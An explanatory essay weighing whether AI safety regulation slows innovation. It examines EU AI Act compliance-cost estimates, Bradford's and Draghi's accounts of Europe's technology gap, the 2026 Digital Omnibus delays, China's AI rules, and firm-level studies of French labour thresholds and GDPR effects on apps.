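# Does AI safety regulation slow innovation?

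## What each side claims, and how rules could slow or speed innovation

AI safety regulation consists of legal duties meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. A developer may have to test a system before release, publish a report on its risks, or tell a regulator when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act is a broad law of this kind, and California and some other US states have narrower ones. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how such laws affect innovation, meaning the creation and spread of new products, methods or knowledge. Some argue that the laws slow innovation and that countries that adopt them will fall behind their rivals (usually China, when Americans make the argument). Others argue that a country can have both safety and innovation, or even that people will not use AI widely until they have reason to trust it.

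JD Vance, the US vice president, made the best-known case against regulation on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He credited the American lead in AI to an open regulatory environment in which firms had felt free to experiment and invest. As examples of onerous rules, he named two European laws: the Digital Services Act, which covers how online platforms handle content, and the GDPR, the privacy law that has applied since 2018. He said small firms must either pay endless legal costs under the GDPR or risk massive fines, and that some simply block European users. He also suspected large companies of asking for safety rules that would protect them from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture.

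International AI summits had been putting more emphasis on innovation before Vice President Vance spoke in Paris. At the first summit, in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but also endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governing them. Six months later in Seoul, the declaration's title included innovation, as published in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). For Paris, President Macron chose innovation, investment, sustainability and inclusion as the main themes, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). The closing statement there still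 listed safety among its priorities, but the United States and Britain did not sign it, the Deccan Herald reported. Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

### What counts as AI safety regulation

Neither of Vance's two examples is an AI safety law, which affects how much anyone can learn from them. Privacy law limits what a firm may do with personal data, whether the firm uses it as an input to an AI system or keeps it in a spreadsheet. Competition law restrains what a dominant company may do to its rivals and customers. Labour law sets the terms on which firms hire and dismiss people, and some of its duties begin only when a firm reaches a certain headcount, which can discourage firms from growing. An AI safety duty applies to a system and the harm it might do. A company could comply fully with the GDPR and still release a model that helps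 someone design a pathogen.

All these laws impose paperwork and legal fees, so evidence about one is somewhat relevant to the others. But a finding that the GDPR reduced investment in firms that depend on personal data is, on its own, weak evidence about the effects of a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities.

The AI Act's heaviest duties are partly about safety in the ordinary sense and partly about protecting people from discrimination. They cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. These duties apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI in certain listed sensitive uses such as hiring. The list covers specific uses, not whole industries. In education, for example, the Brussels think tank CEPS explained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the proposed law counted a system as high-risk only if it assessed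 students or helped decide who gets access to education.

### Three meanings of "trade-off"

People who speak of a trade-off between safety and innovation may mean any of three things.

- **Rules cost something.** An engineer who spends a week writing a risk report does not spend that week on the product.
- **Rules reduce total innovation.** After every firm has adjusted, society ends up with fewer new products, methods or ideas than it would otherwise have had.
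- **Rules cost more than they are worth.** The harm they prevent is too small to justify what society gives up.

Almost everyone agrees that rules impose some burden. They do not necessarily reduce total innovation, because a rule may also create demand for new methods or bring in customers who would otherwise have stayed away. A rule that does reduce innovation may still be worth having. Someone could believe that compulsory clinical trials delay new drugs and that the trials are well worth the delay. A pointless form that takes an afternoon to fill in wastes people's time even though it has no visible effect on innovation.

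Defenders of regulation often call the choice between regulation and innovation a "false choice". Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, uses the phrase in the title of her article on privacy, competition and content rules, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She denies that stricter rules inevitably reduce innovation, though according to a summary in The Regulatory Review, *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, she accepts that they sometimes do. The phrase therefore means only that more regulation does not always reduce total innovation. Someone can use it and still think that compliance costs are large or that a particular rule is not worth having.

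Much of the public argument is too general to reveal a disagreement. Miriam Vogel, who heads the organisation EqualAI, told a US House panel in September 2026 that effective AI governance does not slow innovation (Revell, 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*). Vance objected to *excessive* regulation. Both could be right, since nobody favours excessive rules or opposes effective ones, and they would have to name a specific rule before they could disagree.

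### How rules could slow innovation

Compliance cost is the money, time and staff that a firm spends to meet a rule. Much of it is fixed, meaning it does not shrink with the size of the firm. Suppose a rule costs every firm €30,000 a year. For a start-up with revenue of €300,000, that is 10% of revenue and could put it out of business. For a company with revenue of €3 billion, it is 0.001%.

The figure of €30,000 is close to a real forecast. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021)
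estimated the yearly cost of meeting the five requirements for one AI system that had cost €170,000 to develop. Their report, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, was written for the European Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act. They listed the tasks each requirement would involve, assigned standard working times to them, and added the cost of extra staff and of outside data and services. The total came to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. The most expensive item was robustness and accuracy, at €10,733, followed by human oversight at €7,764. To account for work that careful firms would do without any law, and for learning over time, they then cut the estimate for 2025 by about 36%, which leaves roughly €18,700.

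These figures are predictions from 2021, before the law's text was final, so they don't measure what firms have paid. The costs are also per system rather than per firm. A company with a hundred high-risk systems would pay about €2.9 million, though that would be only 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of €3 billion.

Small firms face a bigger bill if they have to build a quality-management system, a documented set of internal procedures that an outside body can audit. Renda and colleagues put the first-year cost of setting one up and bringing one product to market at

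$$C = F + V \times \frac{n}{100}$$

where *n* is the number of employees (up to 100), *F* the part of the cost that every firm pays and *V* the part that grows with staff. From their breakdown, *F* comes to between €167,000 and €236,000. For a firm of ten people the formula gives about €177,000 to €252,000, or some €18,000 to €25,000 a head. For a firm of a hundred it gives €264,000 to €401,000, which is at most €4,000 a head. The inputs rest heavily on one specialist's experience with medical devices, and the even split of set-up and audit costs between fixed and variable is an assumption. Still, almost any plausible split would leave the smaller firm paying more per person.

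Cost estimates like these are easily distorted when others reuse them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed law, calculated that it would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS, whose researchers had led the original study, replied that the calculation seemed to apply the 17% to all AI investment, although the study had assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk, and that it ignored what firms already do. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, argued that a quality-management system would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized firm by 40%. He assumed turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, which implies a cost of €400,000. That matches the upper estimate for set-up plus the first year's upkeep for a firm with no existing system. In later years, upkeep would cost €71,400, about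 7% of the same profits.

CEPS has the stronger case on the arithmetic, but the original forecast also understates some costs. It leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants. It also prices a firm's own labour on audit and certification at €32 an hour, which most of the experts at the researchers' workshop thought too low for AI staff.

Legal uncertainty can harm firms even where compliance turns out to cost little. A firm that cannot tell whether a rule covers its product has to prepare as if it does, pay for advice, or build something else. When the Commission consulted on its plans for AI, at least 74 of the 408 position papers it received criticised the definition of "high-risk" as unclear or in need of improvement. Renda and colleagues found that it was also unclear who has to prove compliance when one company builds an AI system and another puts it into a product.

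Some of the businesses interviewed thought they might avoid regulated AI altogether. A firm that drops a product pays nothing to comply, so the measured compliance cost of a law falls as the law deters more firms. A low total could therefore mean that a rule is cheap to follow or that it has deterred firms.

Delay is the hardest cost to estimate. A company loses sales while it waits for a certificate, and because AI moves fast, its product may be out of date by the time the certificate arrives. A six-month wait would cost a company €500,000 on a system that would have earned €1 million a year, many times the yearly cost of compliance in the Commission's study. Renda and colleagues acknowledged the cost of entering the market late but did not estimate it. They also warned that outside bodies qualified to assess AI systems were in very short supply, which would make queues more likely.

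### How rules could speed innovation

A single rulebook can be cheaper than many. A company that sells in every EU country would rather satisfy one AI law than 27, and in the United States people make the same argument for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. How much a firm saves depends on whether the authorities in each place interpret the common text the same way, which in Europe they often do not. Replacing 27 sets of rules with one also saves money only if the 27 already exist or are on their way. Voss complained that the Commission's advance assessment of the GDPR counted the savings from harmonisation but not the costs of compliance.

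Regulation might also raise demand by giving users a reason to trust AI products. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system usually cannot check how well it works. If all sellers claim that their products are safe and buyers cannot tell which claims are true, careful developers have trouble charging more for safer products, and some buyers stay away. A legal minimum standard backed by real inspections could bring those buyers in. If nobody enforces the standard or the public does not trust it, developers pay to comply without gaining customers.

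A serious accident harms its victims, and it can also turn the public against a whole technology and bring in harsher rules than anyone had proposed before. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, give the example of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. The United States responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which made rigorous clinical trials compulsory. They also give the example of aviation. In 1959, about one in 25,000 flights leaving American or Canadian airports ended in a fatal crash, while in recent years the odds in the United States or the EU have been about 1 in 29 million.

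The aviation numbers show that a heavily regulated industry can become very safe while still growing, but not how much regulation contributed, since engines, radar and pilot training improved over the same decades. A fall in fatal crashes also measures safety rather than innovation. Thalidomide supports the narrower point about backlash, that a rule that prevents a disaster may spare an industry the stricter rule that would have followed.

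The boldest claim on this side is the Porter hypothesis, which the Harvard economist Michael Porter proposed in 1991 and developed with Claas van der Linde in 1995. Writing about pollution, they argued that well-designed rules can prompt innovation worth more than the cost of complying. Pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that has to cut its emissions may find a process that also uses less fuel. They therefore argued that rules should set a goal and let firms choose the method. Economists object that if the better process was profitable all along, the firm shouldn't have needed a law to find it. Porter answered that managers have limited attention and incomplete information, so they miss opportunities. Some firms surely do sometimes, but only evidence can show whether this happens often enough to cover the cost of regulation.

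Regulation appears to have prompted innovation in one digital case. After the GDPR, Apple gave iPhone users a way to stop apps from tracking them, and The Regulatory Review, following Bradford, describes this as an innovation that the law helped bring about. Apple benefited, but partly at the expense of other companies, whose apps lost access to data that Apple kept. The case therefore does not show that innovation rose overall.

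In 1981, the administrative law scholar Richard Stewart distinguished between market innovation and social innovation. Market innovation produces benefits that a firm can sell, such as a faster chip or a better search engine. Social innovation produces benefits to society that the firm cannot sell directly, such as cleaner air or greater safety. Without regulation, firms tend to invest too little in social innovation because most of the benefit goes to others. A rule can therefore reduce market innovation and increase social innovation at the same time.

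Suppose an AI developer moves ten researchers from improving its model's coding to finding out whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Its next product may be slightly worse, and the test they invent may be very valuable but bring in no revenue. A study that counts patents, start-ups or investment would probably record a loss. Anyone who says that regulation reduces *total* innovation needs a way to add product improvements and safety advances together, which the usual statistics don't provide.

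### Who holds which view

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has made the most careful case for light rules. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free by default to try out new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should first have to show serious harm. He contrasted this with the precautionary principle, which requires developers to show that a technology is safe before they use it. He argued that policy built around worst cases prevents the best cases, and that courts and existing law can deal with most harms as they arise. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, the think tank Thierer joined in 2022, praised the Paris speech in the same terms.

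The US now takes a similar position in its diplomacy. In September 2026 the US technology adviser Michael Kratsios asked the G20 countries to apply existing law to AI first and to write new rules only for genuinely novel situations, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. Industry leaders were divided, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, urged the same governments to set up safety testing.

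Thierer allows for precaution where a harm is probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He and supporters of AI safety law disagree mainly about this exception. Courts can compensate people injured by a faulty product, but they can do little after an engineered epidemic. The governments at Bletchley thought that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and that nobody could predict those models' abilities well. Someone who thinks such harm is likely enough can accept most of Thierer's argument and still want models tested before release.

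In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, argued that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented, which he called a form of murder. He listed the precautionary principle, tech ethics and risk management among the ideas he considers enemies. His list of heroes includes leading figures in effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as markets allow. He has a serious point, since people do die when a cure is delayed, but the same count has to include the people a dangerous system might kill, and Andreessen gives them almost no weight.

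President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two weeks after the manifesto and two days before the Bletchley summit. His administration held that the country would get the benefits of AI only if it dealt with the risks. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. It also stated, in a passage that Eguiluz and colleagues quote, that "responsible innovation, competition, and collaboration" would allow the country to lead in AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, calling it a barrier to innovation. It had been in force for less than fifteen months, too short a time to show whether it helped or hindered innovation.

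Some scholars of AI ethics and law dispute what should count as innovation. Eguiluz and colleagues take it to mean *responsible* innovation, and ask whether a technology that systematically violates people's rights counts at all. If harmful products are excluded by definition, blocking them cannot reduce innovation, even if it reduces the supply of new technology. This definition also doesn't address critics' concern that rules may keep useful products from appearing.

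Their argument about timing is stronger. Vance wanted governments to hold back because the industry was just taking off. Eguiluz and colleagues reply with a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when its harms are hard to foresee, but by the time the harms are plain, changing it has become slow and expensive. They favour rules that begin early and adapt, along with regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products under a regulator's supervision before selling them. But the dilemma is also a problem for early rules, because a government that acts early may guard against the wrong thing.

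They also object that treating innovation as a single quantity ignores who benefits and who is harmed. They cite credit-scoring systems that disadvantage low-income applicants, predictive policing software trained on racially skewed data, and automated decisions about welfare and healthcare that people struggle to contest. Such a system may mainly benefit the lender or agency that runs it, while harming people who had no say in whether to use it. A count of patents or start-ups would include the credit-scoring tool as an innovation even if it wrongly turned those applicants away.

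## What comparisons between countries show

The European Union regulates digital technology more strictly than the United States does and has far fewer large technology companies. People who expect AI safety rules to slow innovation often point to this contrast. Their best-known evidence comes from *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a 2024 report that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote at the European Commission's request. About 70% of foundational AI models (large models on which others build products) since 2017 came from the United States. Among the main AI start-ups, American companies received 61% of worldwide funding, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6% (ANSA, 2024).

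### What Draghi blamed

Draghi counted around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the EU, in a passage Patrick Collison quotes in *Draghi on Europe*. Draghi objected that many of these laws prescribe how firms must behave before any harm has appeared. One of his examples was the AI Act, which sets extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. American regulators, by contrast, tend to step in only after evidence of harm emerges, according to the think tank Bruegel.

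According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, Draghi praised the ambitions behind the GDPR and the AI Act but warned that their complexity and overlaps could hold back AI in European industry. He wanted simpler rules and a GDPR that every country applies in the same way, but did not ask for repeal. By September 2025 he had gone further and called for a pause on the AI Act's high-risk rules, Markeviciute (2025) reported for Euronews.

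Draghi, though, saw a static industrial structure as the root of Europe's weakness in technology. Carmakers have dominated Europe's research spending for two decades, while in the United States the biggest spenders changed from car and drug companies to software and hardware firms and then to digital ones. European universities and research institutes find commercial uses for only about a third of the inventions they patent. The EU's main fund for radically new technologies had €256 million to spend in 2024, compared with $4.1 billion for DARPA, the American defence research agency. Successful European start-ups then struggle to finance expansion and to sell across fragmented national markets, so many turn to American investors and customers.

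It is also hard to blame recent laws for the whole gap, because Draghi traced the start of Europe's falling behind in productivity to the mid-1990s, when it failed to profit from the internet. The GDPR began to apply in 2018 and the first parts of the AI Act in 2025.

Critics of regulation also cite companies that leave the EU. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), which treats regulation as the main problem, reports that 40 of the 147 "unicorns" (private start-ups worth over $1 billion) founded in the EU have moved abroad, mostly to the United States. But founders might also move to be near investors or to reach a bigger market, and the count includes companies that left for any reason.

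### Did lenient law build Silicon Valley?

About a decade earlier, the law professor Anupam Chander had made a more specific argument in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*. He credited American internet companies' success partly to weak privacy law and to rules that shielded them from liability. The best-known of these rules is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which a website is generally not liable for what its users post. A young company that hosts millions of posts could hardly survive if it had to defend each one in court.

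Tal Zarsky, whom Bradford quotes, saw "an inescapable linkage" between the strength of privacy laws and the level of innovation in information technology. He suggested that there might have been no Facebook, Gmail or Amazon if the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive had applied worldwide.

The mechanism is plausible for companies that depend on users' posts and personal data. AI developers also need a lot of data, so the privacy half of the argument partly applies to them. But the argument offers little evidence about the effects of a duty to test models for dangerous abilities.

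### Bradford's reply

Bradford accepts that Europe trails badly but denies that its digital rules are the main reason. She first notes that Europe regulated the digital economy lightly before 2010, when the Commission opened its first antitrust investigation into Google. The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected platforms in much the same way as Section 230 does in the US, and the 1995 privacy directive was weaker than the GDPR. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, but no comparable European company appeared in those years.

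This is strong evidence that something besides strict regulation was holding Europe back. It is weaker evidence against Zarsky's argument, because the 1995 directive he blamed was already in force in Europe when Facebook started. The absence of a European Google in 1998 also can't show whether the much heavier rules of the 2010s and 2020s have hurt later companies, including all of today's AI start-ups. Europe could have been behind for other reasons and still have been slowed further by those rules.

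Bradford also argues that EU rules are milder than critics suggest. Each law is a compromise among 27 governments and is also meant to make trade within the EU easier. Without the GDPR, she writes, Europe would have 27 privacy laws. The same point is more speculative for AI, since nobody knows how many of the 27 countries would have passed their own AI laws.

Bradford's next premise is that the EU has enforced its rules mainly against large American companies. It ruled against Microsoft in 2004, Intel in 2009 and Google three times between 2017 and 2019, and few people think these companies stopped innovating. She admits they might have innovated even more without the rules.

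The bigger weakness is that these firms are the ones best able to cope with regulation. They grew up under American law and were already rich when they first dealt with European regulators. Google had enough staff to spend what it said were "hundreds of years of human time" on complying with the GDPR. Fines are also a poor guide to which companies a law burdens, because a start-up that no regulator investigates still has to pay for legal advice. Comparing only large companies that survived also leaves out any company that gave up or never started.

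Bradford then offers four other explanations for the gap.

- **A fragmented market.** The EU has 24 official languages and many national differences in tax and consumer law. In 2015, only 4% of the digital services that people used in the EU came from another member state. About 70% of European unicorns had to expand abroad early, against 50% of American ones.
- **Thin capital markets.** European start-ups have relied more on banks, which avoid risky bets. American pension funds and university endowments put large sums into venture capital, while rules in Europe largely keep pension funds out of it. The shortfall is worst in the late funding rounds that turn a promising firm into a large one.
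- **Harsh bankruptcy law.** In much of Europe, founders who fail stay liable for their debts longer and keep fewer of their possessions. John Armour's comparison of the United States with ten European jurisdictions found that such laws discourage people from starting risky businesses.
- **Weak recruitment of foreign talent.** Immigrants founded or co-founded 55% of America's billion-dollar start-ups, by a 2018 count. The EU's visa for skilled workers has high salary thresholds, and countries interpret its rules differently.

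All four explanations are plausible, and Draghi also names the first two, but some of them overlap with regulation. Fragmentation is partly a result of regulation itself. Bradford's examples include French requirements on software updates and national levies on video services. She replies that the problem is complexity rather than strictness, and Draghi largely agrees. Capital may also depend on the rules, because investors who expect high compliance costs will put less money into European firms. If so, the shortage of capital would be one of the ways regulation does harm rather than a rival explanation.

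The causes Bradford proposes instead also do badly on the test she applies to regulation. She dismisses strict rules as the explanation partly because Europe produced no technology giants even without them. In the OECD's comparison, entrepreneurs faced the lowest personal costs of failure in the United States, Canada and Turkey, and some of the highest in Sweden. Yet Turkey has produced no company like Google, while Sweden produced Spotify, one of the few European technology companies that Bradford thinks people everywhere know. Bankruptcy law could still matter, since a factor can influence the outcome without deciding it alone, but the same is true of regulation.

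Bradford's evidence therefore supports the claim that digital regulation is not the main cause of the gap, but it doesn't support the claim that regulation has no effect. She mostly limits herself to the first claim, and she concedes that her four factors are hard to weigh against one another. But she goes too far when she calls the causal link between strict rules and a weak industry "a perception, and not a reality".

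She acknowledges that the GDPR's costs fall hardest on smaller companies and that it may strengthen the largest ones. With weak enforcement, firms may even have paid these costs without people getting the privacy they were promised. She thought it was too early for definite conclusions about AI rules because the AI Act was not yet in force when she wrote.

Zarsky praised the article in a March 2025 review for Jotwell, but wrote that each of her arguments about the timing, purpose and targets of EU rules "can be countered", though he didn't explain how. He described the research on the GDPR as inconclusive, which was more cautious than his claim ten years earlier of an "inescapable linkage".

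European regulation has also sometimes helped European firms. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) gives the example of GSM, the mobile phone standard that the EU made compulsory while the United States let several standards compete. Nokia and Ericsson, which had helped to develop GSM, became world leaders in network equipment in the 1990s. But in digital services, the paper finds that Europe has often exported its rules without producing strong companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though the views are the two researchers' own. GSM gave firms a single set of rules, and an AI safety duty would have that advantage only if it replaced several sets of national rules.

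### How the EU softened its AI law

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses include hiring, exams and loan decisions. Most other systems face light obligations or none. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. All developers of these models must provide some documentation, and those whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

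The rules on general-purpose models nearly failed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI and lobbied against the duties. Both also needed far more capital than they could easily find in Europe, as ANSA noted, so lighter rules alone would not have let them catch up with OpenAI. The December 2023 compromise kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for the largest models. It also exempted many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, from some of the paperwork.

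The EU's AI Act came under pressure again once it began to apply. According to PYMNTS, the heads of about 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked the Commission in July 2025 to "stop the clock" for two years. The same month, Meta refused to sign the code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. The code is voluntary, but Meta must still comply with the Act.

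On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026) announcement. The amendments delayed duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. They also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people.

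Late technical standards contributed to the delay, along with lobbying. Companies can most easily show that they comply by following official standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) timeline dates the first standard to October 2026, and that standard covers only quality management. A company trying to meet the original August 2026 deadline would have had to guess what much of the law required in practice.

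Few people are satisfied with the changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls them "more cosmetic than real" because they give more time without fixing what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. Businesses told Politico that the EU's wider simplification drive, which also covers fields such as energy and chemicals, was too slow, costly and complicated. Digital-rights groups think the drive goes too far, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*.

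The retreat is good evidence that European leaders fear the Act will harm innovation, but not that the high-risk duties have done so, because those duties have never applied. Companies may still have changed their plans in anticipation, but we could only find that out from data on the companies themselves.

### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Britain has no general AI law. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, apply their own powers to AI, and the government's AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers. Bradford counts fourteen European companies among the world's 100 most valuable unicorns in January 2024, six of them British. Britain had about five times as many per head as the EU, although it followed EU digital law until 2020 and kept the GDPR afterwards. Britain has Europe's most developed capital markets, which fits Bradford's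 explanation, though six companies are a small sample.

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that mainly promotes the technology. It lets the government investigate misuse and advise companies but sets no fines. Japan has also let developers train AI on copyrighted works, within limits, since 2019. It still has not produced a rival to the leading American developers, so lenient law alone is not enough to create one.

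South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding law in force since January 2026, requires risk management for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring, labels on AI-generated content, and safety measures for the largest models. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law is too new and too lightly enforced for its effect on innovation to be clear yet.

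Adding countries helps less than it might seem to. Suppose that the gap between the United States and the EU depends on five differences, namely digital rules and Bradford's four causes. In the simplest case,

$$G = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3 + b_4x_4 + b_5x_5$$

where *G* is the gap, each *x* is the size of one difference and each *b* is how much that difference matters. Even if someone could measure *G* and every *x*, one equation cannot determine five unknown *b*s. The effect of digital rules, *b*₁, could be nil or large, and the other four could make up the rest. Britain, Japan and South Korea supply more equations, but each also brings new unknowns, such as language or the power of established industrial groups.

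A successful technology industry could also be the cause of lenient rules rather than their result. Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent more than $55 million on lobbying the US government in 2021, and Bradford thinks that such lobbying helps to explain why American law is so light. Europe has few large technology companies of its own, so it could regulate when the costs seemed to fall mainly on foreign firms.

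### The race with China

American opponents of regulation warned about China well before the current debate about AI. In 2021, members of Congress from both parties argued that antitrust bills would weaken the United States against Chinese competitors. The same argument against AI safety rules depends on the rules slowing American developers substantially and on Chinese developers facing no comparable burden.

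China's early internet gives some support to the argument that regulation slows innovation. Jack Ma, who co-founded the online retailer Alibaba, credited its growth partly to a lack of regulation, and Bradford agrees that China long let its technology companies expand with few constraints. But the government also blocked Google and Facebook, which left the home market to Chinese firms.

China now regulates its AI companies more closely than it once did. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has been responsible for what its system produces, including politically forbidden content. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry labels. The 2023 rules were in force when DeepSeek developed the cheap,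 capable models that surprised American investors in January 2025.

China also regulates AI, so a regulated America would not be racing an unregulated rival. China's example shows that substantial rules can coexist with fast progress, but DeepSeek might still have moved faster without them. The rules apply mainly to services offered to the public and exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese laboratory can train and study a powerful model before most of the duties begin. They are also chiefly meant to control information. An American law that required testing whether models can help with biological weapons would impose different work, possibly at an earlier stage.

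Whether the United States would lose its lead under a law requiring tests before a model is released depends on how long the tests take and how far ahead American developers are. A month of testing matters much more to a developer with a six-week lead than to one with a year's lead. The law could also apply to Chinese companies that offer their models in the United States, but it could not make them run the same tests before releasing a model in China.

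## What studies of firms, investors and users have measured

Economists can learn more by comparing firms subject to a rule with similar firms that are exempt than by comparing whole countries. The most careful studies of this kind concern labour and privacy law, and the evidence on the AI Act is newer and more limited.

### French firms with 49 employees

In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this jump in costs to study patenting. Successful innovation usually makes a firm grow, so firms just below 50 employees have the least reason to innovate if crossing that threshold is expensive. They found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just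 below the threshold.

Firms of that size might be unusual for some other reason, so the three economists also studied how firms responded when their export markets grew. A company that sells pumps to Brazil benefits when Brazil buys more pumps, regardless of what the company does. Such growth generally led French firms to innovate more, but firms just below the threshold responded much less.

A simplified version of their model shows why the effect is strongest just below the line. Suppose a firm has *n* product lines, each earning a profit of π, and the regulation works like a tax at rate τ on all the profits of any firm above the threshold. If one more product line would take the firm over the threshold, its gain from that innovation is

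$$(1-\tau)(n+1)\pi - n\pi = \pi\,[1-\tau(n+1)]$$

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the French rules are equivalent to a tax of about 2.6%. If a firm with ten product lines crossed the threshold with its next innovation, it would keep about 71% of the reward, because the tax would fall on the ten old lines as well as the new one. A firm already over the threshold would keep 97.4%.

The estimated loss for the whole economy is 5.7% of innovation (5.4% in the earlier working paper), enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from firms innovating less, not from there being fewer or smaller firms.

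Only incremental innovation fell, whether a patent's importance was measured by later citations or by the novelty of its text. A small improvement might take a firm from 49 employees to 52, which brings all the new duties but hardly any growth to pay for them. A breakthrough could take it to 200, where the duties matter much less. Firms near the threshold therefore give up on small improvements but keep trying for big ones.

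The drop below the threshold is solid evidence, but the 5.7% estimate depends on the model, since nobody has observed France without these rules. The estimate also counts small and large innovations together, so it could overstate the loss to society. And welfare in the model depends only on consumption, which leaves out any benefits employees get from a works council or a safety committee.

AI safety rules can have thresholds too. A developer might train a slightly smaller model to stay under the AI Act's computing threshold, though a firm can't avoid the Act's high-risk duties by staying small. The 5.7% figure can't be applied to either set of rules, because the cost of a works council is quite different from the cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities.

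Some labour laws seem to have increased innovation. In *Labor Laws and Innovation*, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian compared patents and citations across countries that changed their labour laws at different times. They found more innovation where the law made it harder to dismiss employees. Their explanation is that most ambitious projects fail, and people are more willing to attempt them if they won't lose their jobs for failing.

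This evidence is weaker than the French evidence because it compares countries, and a government that rewrites its dismissal law may also be changing much else. Aghion and colleagues also cite a study by Griffith and Macartney, who found that employment protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation, the reverse of the French result. Acharya's finding and the French one can both be right, because a works council adds a cost when a firm grows, while a dismissal law changes who bears the risk of failure. A duty to test AI systems is more like the works council in this respect, though a test might also give a cautious developer the confidence to release a system.

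### Apps and investors after the GDPR

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that half as many new apps arrived in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

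In *Response*, the Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) object that the study by Janßen and colleagues lacks a control condition, a comparison showing what would have happened without the law. They think Google removed most of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it began its first large clear-out of outdated ones. At the end of March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, the store lost 116,654 apps in a single day. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the GDPR, much as it had before. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies and thought the timing ruled them out, but Kollnig and Binns reply that Janßen's team overlooked the clear-out.

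The GDPR also applied to apps in Apple's store, so that store isn't a true control group. It is still a useful check, because a law that made apps unviable should have done so in both stores. But Apple charges developers $99 a year, while Google charged $25 once, so Google's store had probably collected more abandoned apps, and any new burden might have led to their removal. The GDPR may well have removed some apps, but a third looks too high. The fall in new apps is harder to explain by the removal of old ones, although Google was also tightening its review of new apps at the time.

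A developer who deletes a neglected torch app to avoid writing a privacy policy has little in common with a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. A safety law that covers only those models wouldn't apply to small app makers. The AI Act's high-risk duties could apply to some of them, so the fall in new apps is a reason for concern about those duties.

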